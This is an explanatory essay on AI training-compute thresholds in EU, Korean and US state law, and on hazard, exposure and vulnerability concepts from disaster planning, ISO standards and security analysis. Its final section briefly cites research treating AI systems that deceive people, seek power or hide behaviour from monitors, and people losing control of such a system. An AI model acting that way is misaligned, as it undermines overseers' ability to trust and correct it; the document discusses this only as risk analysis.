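# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in AI risk, and what a training-compute threshold can measure of them

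## What a training-compute threshold is and what it is meant to detect

A training-compute threshold is a rule that places duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence model once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. Lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and several American states have adopted such thresholds for general-purpose models, which handle text, code and images across many subjects and underlie products such as chatbots. The thresholds are meant to identify the few models that could cause large-scale harm and put their developers under closer watch.

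How much harm a model can do depends on both the model and how it is used. Suppose a developer trains a model and keeps it locked in a laboratory, where a dozen researchers test it. The developer could instead offer it to the public, and millions of people might consult it every day. Or a hospital could connect it to the systems that hold patient records and drug orders. The training computation is the same in all three cases, but the possible harm differs. If the model gets a dose wrong in the laboratory, the mistake ends up in a test log. On the public service, it may mislead some of the people who asked. In the hospital, it may go straight into an order and could hurt a patient unless a pharmacist catches it.

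A compute threshold classifies a model the same way in all three settings. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's rules may also cover models that their developers never release.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training involves running a large amount of data through the model and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most of these operations use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, so training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second.

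The total follows from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They leave out utilisation for simplicity and give an example using Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or about 4,100 chips for three months. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, the developer needs about 10,000 of them to finish in the same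 time.

A developer can also estimate the total from the model's design, without reference to hardware. For the transformer networks behind most language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. The developer chooses both inputs before the run starts.

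Proposals and laws differ on which operations to count. After the main run, called pre-training, developers refine a model with smaller rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune so often that constant recounting would be a burden. Those percentages describe the models of 2024. In addition to pre-training, the EU counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material modification.

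### The thresholds in force

A trigger is any test that determines whether a duty applies. A compute threshold is one example, but a trigger could also test a company's revenue or number of users.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in this class by its own decision. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale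 and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European threshold has not changed, despite pressure to update it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to moving it. The EU amended the Act that summer through a regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, added prohibitions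 and simplified paperwork for smaller firms. The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the provision consolidated to 27 July 2026, the day the amendments took effect. The Commission can change it without reopening the Act, by adopting secondary legislation called a delegated act.

California set its threshold ten times higher. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the state's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish a short transparency report when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Frontier developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million,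 including affiliates' revenue, count as "large" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Under the revenue test, two companies could train identical models with more than 10^26 operations, and only the one with higher revenue would have to publish a plan for assessing whether its model might help someone make a weapon. Revenue indicates what a company can afford to spend on managing risk, but is only loosely related to how much risk there is. In the bill's findings, the legislature explains that it chose this design partly to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

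South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP, but combines it with two other criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). Developers of systems that qualify must identify, assess and mitigate risks. The rights criterion concerns effects on people, while the other triggers concern the making of the model or the size of the company. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria and planned to hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year. In August the ministry's notice on how to carry out the safety duties was still a draft, and BSA, a software industry association, asked for a delay in its comment,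 *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

Two more American states have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that the act uses the same 10^26 definition as California's law. Illinois followed in July with an act that, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also places most duties on frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws substantially harmonised but notes that Illinois adds a compulsory audit by an independent third party from 2028. No comparable federal rule is now in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers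 to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 is smaller in practice than it looks. Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes around twenty months. They also estimated that renting the computing would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, at 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

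### From compute to risk

Laws that set training-compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. Capability means what a model can do when someone gets it to perform at its best, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. Capability is in turn a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler describe the justification for using compute as a chain of correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk.

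Loss measures how far a model's predictions fall from the data, so lower is better. It falls in regular patterns, known as scaling laws, as training compute grows, and this relationship is the best-measured part of the chain. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at useful tasks, but less regularly. On some tasks, performance got worse as models grew before it improved again. Some abilities appeared suddenly, or seemed to because the tests gave credit only for fully correct answers.

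Heim and Koessler connect capability to risk in two ways. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is also likely to attract more users, who rely on it more heavily, so its failures matter more. If so, training compute gives some information, though very indirect, about how widely a model is used and how heavily people rely on it. But Heim and Koessler also note that more capable models are more accurate and harder to manipulate, which makes some failures rarer. In 2024 they knew of no data showing which effect was larger.

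Each imperfect link in the chain from compute to risk weakens the correlation between the two. Suppose, for illustration only, that the correlation at every link is 0.8, which is high, and that each quantity depends linearly on the one before it and on nothing else in the chain. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured the real correlations. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

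*Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. It also calls for adjusting the compute figure over time and adding capability benchmarks, and it allows for considering how a provider places the model on the market. The 10^25 presumption, however, does not take market placement into account. It better fits the description in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, which says that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

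### Why count compute at all

Training compute is a crude measure of risk, so the case for using it rests mostly on practicality. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator needs a number it can get early and cheaply, when better measures of risk are not yet available.

Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from a model's specifications or from records of chip use. The result is a single number that means the same thing from year to year, whereas capability tests go out of date as models get better at them.

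Training compute is also known in advance, because large runs are expensive and companies plan them carefully. They can therefore say before training whether a model will cross a threshold. This matters for any duty that should apply during training, such as guarding the model against theft. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained or count its users before it is released.

A compute threshold is also hard to evade, at least in the short run. With a given architecture and training algorithm, cutting compute produces a weaker and probably less dangerous model. By contrast, a developer might train a model to score differently on a particular benchmark without changing its abilities much. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

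The last practical advantage is that outsiders could check the number, though this is not an established practice. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rented and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter of November 2026 in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. Among other things, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

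California has written much the same preferences into law. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and, when recommending changes, aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outside parties can verify. Any replacement for compute in that law will have to meet these criteria reasonably well, however much better it tracks risk.

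Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter, a simple first test that selects cases for closer study without settling what must be done about them. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level, and carries out the fuller study only if it does. In their view, cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. Crossing a compute threshold can reasonably oblige a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model. It can also justify a few precautions, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Lasting safety measures should depend on what the evaluations find.

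The laws follow this pattern fairly closely. Once a large developer in California crosses the compute threshold, it must define its own capability thresholds and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. But a capability threshold still measures the model, and only the model stayed the same between the laboratory and the hospital. Heim and Koessler recognise that risk also depends on who wants to misuse AI systems and on how well society copes with attacks and failures. For harms that arise from how an organisation applies a model, they look to separate rules on the application, which they expect to depend on the type of use and usually not on training compute.

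## How disaster management, safety engineering and ISO standards divide risk into parts

Disaster planners divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and a United Nations working group agreed on definitions of these terms in 2016. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in places where a hazard can strike. Vulnerability means the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. The group counted dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills as hazards alongside earthquakes and storms, so the terms already apply to technology.

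Planners describe a hazard by its location, strength, frequency and probability. They can estimate all of these for a valley where nobody lives, so a hazard's size can be a poor guide to the damage it does. The largest known tsunami by wave height struck Lituya Bay in Alaska in 1958. UNDRR's *Risk*, a chapter of the UN disaster office's 2019 global assessment, attributes the relatively light damage to how little there was to destroy in the area. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had far smaller waves but killed more than 230,000 people.

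### Two towns on one river

Suppose that two towns stand on the same river, and that in any year there is a 1% chance of a flood high enough to reach both. The upstream town has 4,000 houses on low ground. They stand on raised brick foundations, and the flood would destroy 10% of their value on average. The downstream town has only 1,000 houses on low ground, but they are timber houses at street level and would lose 60%. Every house is worth $200,000. The expected loss per year is then:

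upstream: 0.01 × 4,000 × $200,000 × 0.10 = $800,000

downstream: 0.01 × 1,000 × $200,000 × 0.60 = $1,200,000

The hazard is the same for both towns. The upstream town has four times the exposure, but the downstream town has six times the vulnerability, so the downstream town's expected loss is 1.5 times the upstream town's.

The UN terminology defines disaster risk as a probabilistic "function" of the factors over a stated period but gives no particular formula, so multiplying them is a choice. *Impact and risk*, a guide from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. GFDRR's analysts also repeat the calculation for floods of different sizes, because a rare, deep flood does damage that a common, shallow one does not. They then combine the results into an expected annual impact.

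Separating the factors helps a town choose how to reduce its risk. The downstream town could halve its expected loss, to $600,000 a year, in any of three ways. It could persuade the government to build a reservoir that halves the chance of a flood, move 500 of the houses uphill, or rebuild all of them so that a flood takes 30% of their value instead of 60%. With the reservoir, a flood would still cost the town $120 million, but with either of the other plans it would cost $60 million. Only the reservoir would also protect the upstream town.

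The UN definition of disaster risk includes a fourth term, capacity, which is the strengths and resources a community has for managing risk. Coping capacity is the part people use once something has gone wrong. If the upstream town has pumps, insurance and an evacuation plan, its schools may reopen in two weeks, while families downstream spend the winter in temporary housing. Measuring the percentage of damage to houses leaves out most of this difference. An analyst can count it under capacity or vulnerability, but should count it only once.

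The result also depends on the unit of loss. If the downstream houses were worth $50,000 each, the expected loss there would fall to $300,000 a year, and the town would look safer than its neighbour, even though the same number of families would still lose more than half the value of their homes. UNDRR also objects to risk assessments that count only assets, because they give most weight to the people who own the most. It favours adding "well-being losses", which account for whether a household can keep eating and paying its bills while it rebuilds.

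A planner also cannot use one list of exposed things for every hazard. UNDRR's earlier global models relied on registers of buildings, which suited earthquakes. Such a register would have missed almost all the harm from the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and cost Guinea an estimated 9.4% of its GDP but did not damage buildings.

### Climate risk and the fourth factor

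The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the same three factors but defines them slightly differently. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines a hazard as a physical event or trend. Exposure covers species, ecosystems, public services and cultural assets as well as tangible assets. Vulnerability includes a lack of capacity to cope and adapt, so capacity is not a separate factor.

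*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), the panel's guidance to its authors, tells them not to write that climate change increases "flood risk" if they have looked only at how often floods happen or how high the water rises. Damage can fall while floods become more frequent, if people move away or build better defences. Authors who hold exposure and vulnerability constant have to say so, because changes in society can affect whether risk rises or falls.

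Their example of food security shows that exposure isn't always geographic. When drought threatens a harvest, the people exposed are those who depend on the crop, wherever they live. Their vulnerability depends on how easily they can find and afford other food. Someone who eats only that crop is more likely to go hungry than someone who eats a dozen staples, even if both buy from the same failed harvest.

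Reisinger and colleagues also recognised that responses to climate change can create risks. A policy may fail, or it may succeed but do damage elsewhere, as when crops grown for fuel use land that could have grown food. They thought the three factors did not generally apply to such risks, because a climatic event may play no direct part in them. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) went further in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* and proposed response as a fourth determinant of risk.

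They gave two main reasons for counting the response separately. First, assessments often left responses out, although for some risks the response may affect the outcome more than anything else. Second, vulnerability already included the capacity to respond, but that capacity is different from what people actually do. For example, a city can have a good evacuation plan that its mayor is afraid to use. Counting the response separately lets an analyst examine the mayor's decision, including a decision to do nothing.

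One of their cases is the European heatwave of 2018, when railway lines buckled. The extreme heat was the hazard, the track's tolerance of heat was its vulnerability, and how long it stayed hot was its exposure. The response came from another part of the transport system, so a study of only rails and temperatures would omit it. Authorities had restricted shipping because rivers were low, which left freight with fewer alternatives to the railway.

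A response to one risk can also change the other factors and make another risk worse. As catches of open-water fish decline, small-scale Caribbean fishers tend to turn to shallow waters, where some of their methods damage coral reefs. Reefs reduce the energy of incoming waves by 97% on average. Losing them leaves the coast more exposed to hurricanes, and fishers who have already spent their savings have less to rebuild with.

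The IPCC's *Increasingly complex climate-related risks*, a diagram adapted from Simpson and colleagues, keeps hazard, vulnerability and exposure as the determinants of risk and describes them as "shaped by responses". It includes responses without quite making them a fourth factor. This changes how the factors are counted more than it changes the substance, because in either version an estimate of risk goes out of date when people change their behaviour, even if the hazard stays the same.

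### From hazard to harm in a medical device

Safety engineers start with a product and then consider the people it might injure. Much of their vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish for committees that write safety standards. The guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Its 1999 definition of harm, which a Chinese medical-device standard reproduces, is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (Standards of China, 2008).

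ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, puts a step called the hazardous situation between the hazard and the harm. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* defines this as a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one or more hazards. Van Vroonhoven led the working group responsible for the standard.

*Hazard and hazardous situation*, an article by the consultancy Johner Institute, describes a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medication, which leads to a patient being harmed. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong drug are all potential sources of harm, so each fits the definition of a hazard, and companies argue about which one to record. The article recommends using the word only for the last step in the sequence before the hazardous situation. The bug is then a root cause, and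 the wrong drug is the hazard. The patient is in a hazardous situation when a nurse brings the drug to the bedside, and the allergic reaction that may follow is the harm.

An annex to the standard gives each of the last two steps its own probability. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. A hazardous situation does not always injure someone, so the probability of harm is P1 × P2 (Outsourced Pharma, 2021).

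Suppose a software bug causes the wrong drug to reach a patient in one order out of 10,000 (P1), and one in 20 of those patients suffers harm (P2). The probability of harm is one in 200,000 per order, so a hospital system that handles a million orders a year should expect five injured patients. If a pharmacist checks the orders and catches half of the errors, P1 halves and the expected number falls to 2.5, although the bug is unchanged. If the same program serves newborn wards, where a wrong drug is more dangerous, P2 might be one in five. Without the pharmacist, the expected number would then be 20.

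P1 therefore includes part of what disaster planners call exposure, and P2 includes much of what they call vulnerability. The severity of the harm also depends on vulnerability, because a dose that makes one patient drowsy may stop another's breathing. ISO 14971 accounts for a device's surroundings through the device's intended use. According to van Vroonhoven, the manufacturer must describe the patients, including any limits to their dexterity or understanding, and say whether the users are professionals in a hospital or lay people at home. This works best for a product with a definite purpose, since a general-purpose chatbot would need a much longer description.

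In Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, O'Leary argued that no one should ever use the two probabilities in practice, because the annex creates no requirements and its diagram is a teaching aid. That is a fair warning against inventing numbers, but the distinction is just as useful for finding out what a pharmacist's check changes and what it doesn't. When nobody can estimate a risk's probability, the standard requires manufacturers to list the possible consequences and use that list to evaluate the risk. ISO's companion guide (2020) has a section on such risks.

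### Grading a failure in a car

ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. To apply it, engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and grade the combination on three scales, one of which is exposure.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E0, for situations too unlikely to consider, to E4. On the scale that uses driving time, E2 is under 1% of operating time, E3 is between 1% and 10%, and E4 is more than 10%.
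- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm. At C2 it is between 90% and 99%, and at C3 less than 90%.

The three grades together give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, or "QM" where ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers look the level up in a table, but if none of the grades is zero, they can add the three digits instead. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM.

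A fault that turns off both headlamps at 90 km/h on an unlit road may cause the car to leave the road and kill someone, so its severity is S3. If drivers spend about 5% of their time on unlit roads at night, the exposure is E3. Most drivers could brake and stay in their lane, but perhaps one in twenty could not, so the controllability is C2. The digits add up to 8, which gives level B. For cars that spend 20% of their time on such roads, the exposure becomes E4 and the level rises to C, although the lamps and the fault are identical. These percentages are illustrative, and manufacturers can disagree about the right grade for a real fault.

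The level does not depend on how likely the lamps are to fail. Engineers assume the failure and use the level to decide how rigorous the design and testing must be. ISO 26262 therefore contains a working trigger that depends on circumstances as well as the product, and engineers can apply it before the first car is on the road. But its exposure scale measures time spent in a situation, not how many people are at risk overall, so a manufacturer would assign the same level to a model that sells 500 cars and one that sells five million.

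### A hazard as a state of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a hazard differently in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. At a chemical plant, the hazard in this sense is chlorine escaping from the plant, not the chlorine in the tank. The wind and the people living downwind are part of the environment.

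Leveson draws the line there because designers can control the plant but not the weather. Her definition also suits accidents in which nothing breaks, such as when two programs each meet their specifications but together open a valve at the wrong moment. Analysts who use her method, system-theoretic process analysis, first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for commands that would be unsafe if given, withheld or mistimed, and work out how that could happen.

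In the hospital, such an analyst might treat any state in which an unchecked drug order can reach a patient as a hazard. That state exists even when the model makes no mistakes, and the hospital can remove it without changing the model. Under ISO 14971, an engineer would be more likely to start with the software and trace how its faults could lead to harm. Both might recommend having a pharmacist check the orders.

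If we assume the worst surroundings, a plant in a desert and an identical plant beside a school have the same hazards, so an inspector can't tell from a list of hazards which plant to visit first. Leveson's earlier book, *Safeware* (1995), accounts for surroundings in its definition of risk. It combines the hazard's severity and likelihood with the chance that the hazard leads to an accident and with how long the hazard lasts, which she calls exposure, or duration.

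### Two official definitions of risk

ISO 31000 gives guidelines for managing risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any departure from what was expected, good or bad. For the company that supplies the hospital's model, a lost contract and a sudden rush of customers are both risks. An injured patient counts only as far as the injury affects the company's objectives. The definition does not require those objectives to include patient safety, though a decent company's would.

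Fields differ on whether risk includes good outcomes. Reisinger and colleagues restricted the word to adverse consequences and warned climate authors that people in finance often use it for results better or worse than expected. Simpson and colleagues included positive outcomes. AI researchers can mix the definitions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an objective and a hazard as a potential source of harm.

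The EU AI Act uses a product-safety definition of risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. This is almost word for word the definition in ISO 14971, but the Act's preamble gives harm a wider meaning that includes psychological, societal and economic harm as well as physical injury. The Act counts the loss to the person harmed, whether or not it interferes with the provider's plans.

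Exposure and vulnerability are not separate terms in this pair, but both affect the probability or the severity, depending on what the analyst is counting. For the upstream town as a whole, the probability of a flood is 1% a year and the severity is $80 million, which covers all 4,000 exposed houses. If the town has 20,000 houses in total and the analyst picks one at random, the chance that it floods this year is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, and the severity is $20,000. Exposure is now part of the probability, while the fragility of the houses is still part of the severity. In the hospital example, much of the vulnerability went into P2, because the question was whether a wrong drug would hurt a patient at all.

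A risk estimate can also leave out exposure entirely. Van Vroonhoven notes that manufacturers may express probability per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or within a population. If one order in 200,000 causes an injury, a clinic with 1,000 orders a year should expect one injury every 200 years, and a hospital network with 100 million orders a year should expect 500 injuries a year. Both would fall in the same square of a chart that plots probability per use against severity, because the probability per order is the same. Article 3 does not specify a unit for probability.

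Under a note to the definition of risk in the 2014 edition of Guide 51, the probability of harm includes exposure to a hazardous situation, the occurrence of a hazardous event and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The AI Act's definition of risk has no such note, although its separate definition of systemic risk refers to the "reach" of general-purpose models.

The pair is still correct, and it is enough for some purposes. An insurer, for example, can multiply 1% by $120 million to get the expected loss in the downstream town. But a mayor cannot use the pair to choose between moving houses and strengthening them, because both plans change it to 1% and $60 million.

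### When the source of harm has intentions

The UN definition of hazard excludes armed conflict and similar unrest, which come under other bodies of law. Security analysts have their own formula for deliberate attacks:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis et al., 2005), a RAND Corporation study of how to divide security funding among American cities, defines threat as the probability of an attack on a particular target, in a particular way, during a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage, and consequence is the expected damage from a successful attack. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year, an 80% chance of succeeding if it happens, and would cause $100 million of damage if it succeeded, the expected loss is $8 million.

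Consequence here includes both the number of people in reach, which a disaster planner would call exposure, and the fragility of whatever the attackers hit. Vulnerability covers only whether the attack gets through. Computer-security specialists use the word even more narrowly, for a specific flaw that an attacker can exploit, so they can count vulnerabilities and fix them one at a time. The ISO companion guide for medical devices uses it this way when it discusses "security vulnerabilities".

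Attackers, unlike earthquakes, may respond to a target's defences by choosing a different target. Suppose the target in the example is one of two similar buildings. An attack on it would succeed 80% of the time, while an attack on the other would succeed 40% of the time, so the attackers choose the first. Its owners then install barriers that cut its figure to 20%. If the threat stayed at 10%, the expected loss would fall from $8 million to $2 million. But the attackers now have a better chance at the second building, and if they switch to it, the expected loss is 0.10 × 0.40 × $100 million, or $4 million. The barriers have then reduced the expected loss by $4 million rather than the $6 million given by the formula, and the remaining loss falls on people who had no say in installing them. One objection to multiplying threat by vulnerability is therefore that it treats the two as independent,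 when the threat to a building depends partly on how vulnerable it is.

Past frequencies are also less informative about attackers than about rivers. A century of records can give a reasonable estimate of how often a river floods, at least while the climate and the riverbed stay much the same. A target may have escaped attack so far because it doesn't interest attackers or because they have lacked the means. A new tool that makes attacks easier can change the threat within months, and past records would not reflect the change. Unlike a flood map, which residents can safely study, a published list of hospitals with unrepaired software flaws would help criminals choose targets.

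Many harms involve no attacker. Chin prefers "risk modelling" to the security term "threat modelling" for AI because "threat" implies an actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. A drug error that begins with a software bug is a problem for the hospital's safety engineers. If someone altered the drug records on purpose, the security formula fits better. The missing pharmacist's check makes both events more dangerous.

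### Where the same word means different things

"Exposure" and "vulnerability" cause the most confusion. UNDRR notes that much of the literature on risk treats vulnerability as people's exposure to risk, which merges the two. In *Unpacking the Semantics of Risk in Climate Change Discourses*, Adamo, Sperotto and colleagues (2024) analysed the IPCC's definitions because they had proved hard to apply in assessments. They started from an account of vulnerability as a disposition, a tendency that belongs to a thing itself, and concluded that exposure is a situation in which a hazard could harm something valuable.

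Exposure and vulnerability can be told apart by what a protective measure changes. A family that moves to higher ground ends its exposure to floods, even though water would ruin its furniture as easily as before. If the family stays and raises its house instead, it reduces its vulnerability, but the property is still exposed because the river reaches the garden. A vulnerability can also belong to something other than the thing that is harmed. In the general theory of risk that Adamo and colleagues used, a fish farmer's fish are at risk of disease and the crowded pens help it spread, so both the fish and the pens have vulnerabilities.

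The table below compares the schemes. A dagger (†) marks a use of "exposure" or "vulnerability" that differs from the United Nations one.

| Scheme | Source of harm | "Exposure" | "Vulnerability" | Ability to limit harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Hazard: a process, phenomenon or human activity | People and tangible assets in hazard-prone places | Conditions that increase susceptibility to harm | Capacity, listed separately |
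| IPCC | Hazard: a physical event or trend | Also covers ecosystems, services and cultural assets † | Also covers lack of capacity to cope and adapt † | Within vulnerability; responses can alter all three factors |
| Simpson and colleagues | Hazard, as in the IPCC scheme | In the railway case, how long the heat lasted † | In the railway case, the track's tolerance of heat | Response, a fourth factor |
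| ISO 14971 | Hazard: a potential source of harm | No separate factor; contact with a hazard creates a "hazardous situation" | No separate factor; in the companion guide, a security flaw † | Risk-control measures, which can lower P1, P2 or severity |
| ISO 26262 | Hazard: a potential source of harm from a malfunction | How often or how long a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous † | No separate factor; partly within severity | Controllability |
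| Leveson | Hazard: a system state that leads to loss in worst-case surroundings | How long the hazardous state lasts † | No separate factor | Control over the system's state |
| ISO 31000 | Risk source | Not in the definition of risk | Not in the definition of risk | Risk treatment |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Not in the definition of risk | Hidden in probability or severity, or lost if probability is per use | Hidden in probability, severity or both | Hidden in probability, severity or both |
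| Security formula | Threat: the probability of an attack | No separate factor; within consequence | The probability that an attack does damage; in computer security, a specific flaw † | Within vulnerability and consequence |

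## Which features of an AI system belong to which factor

To apply hazard, exposure and vulnerability to AI, an analyst has to decide which features of a system belong under each. A language model's tendency to give wrong drug doses is clearly part of the hazard, and a newborn's greater sensitivity to a wrong dose is clearly part of vulnerability. A model's refusal to answer dangerous questions is harder to place, as is a law that limits what a hospital may do with the model. The three main adaptations of the scheme to AI differ on where several such features belong.

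### An equation for safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offered researchers a way to analyse existential risks from AI, which they define as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. For the risk from a particular hazard, they use the same product as GFDRR's disaster analysts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the source of danger is. The equation is meant to be notional, and its multiplication signs show only that the factors interact, so it is more useful for sorting protective measures than for calculation. A chemical company, for example, can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build its plant far from towns (exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and three other researchers had used a similar equation in *Unsolved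 Problems in ML Safety* (2021).

Hendrycks and Mazeika then match each branch of AI safety research to the factors it can reduce. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems less inclined to deceive people or seek power, which reduces the hazard. Monitoring helps people detect misuse and hidden behaviour, which reduces exposure. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, which reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety, which includes using AI to improve computer security, can reduce all three.

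At a chemical plant, "vulnerability" refers to the workers, but in robustness research it refers to the AI system, because an attacker can trick it. A tricked system can hurt people, but an inspector who knows how hard a hospital's model is to trick still doesn't know whether a pharmacist checks its orders.

In an extended version of the equation, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They suggest that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, which would make the risk infinite. Dividing by zero reflects that nobody recovers from extinction, but it also assigns the same infinite risk to a system with a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster and one with a 0.01% chance.

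Their own advice depends on telling such systems apart. They recommend adding "nines of reliability": a system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Under simple assumptions, each extra nine makes a permanent catastrophe ten times less likely, which they consider a large gain. This advice makes more sense if the inability to recover counts as very high vulnerability, because the probability of a catastrophe then still affects the risk.

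### High risk through any one factor

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) stay closer to disaster management and apply its three factors (hazard, exposure and vulnerability) to AI. In a related chapter, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, they show that any one of them can make an AI system high-risk.

Their examples of high hazard include systems that manage road traffic or the electricity supply, because a failure could kill people. They also include software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because biased predictions can lead to unjustified detention. Their example for exposure is the recommender systems on very large online platforms, which EU law defines as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A single recommendation may do little harm, but a small flaw in the system affects many people. Their examples for vulnerability are systems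 used in education and in the care of elderly people, which they would treat as high-risk even if the hazard and exposure were low.

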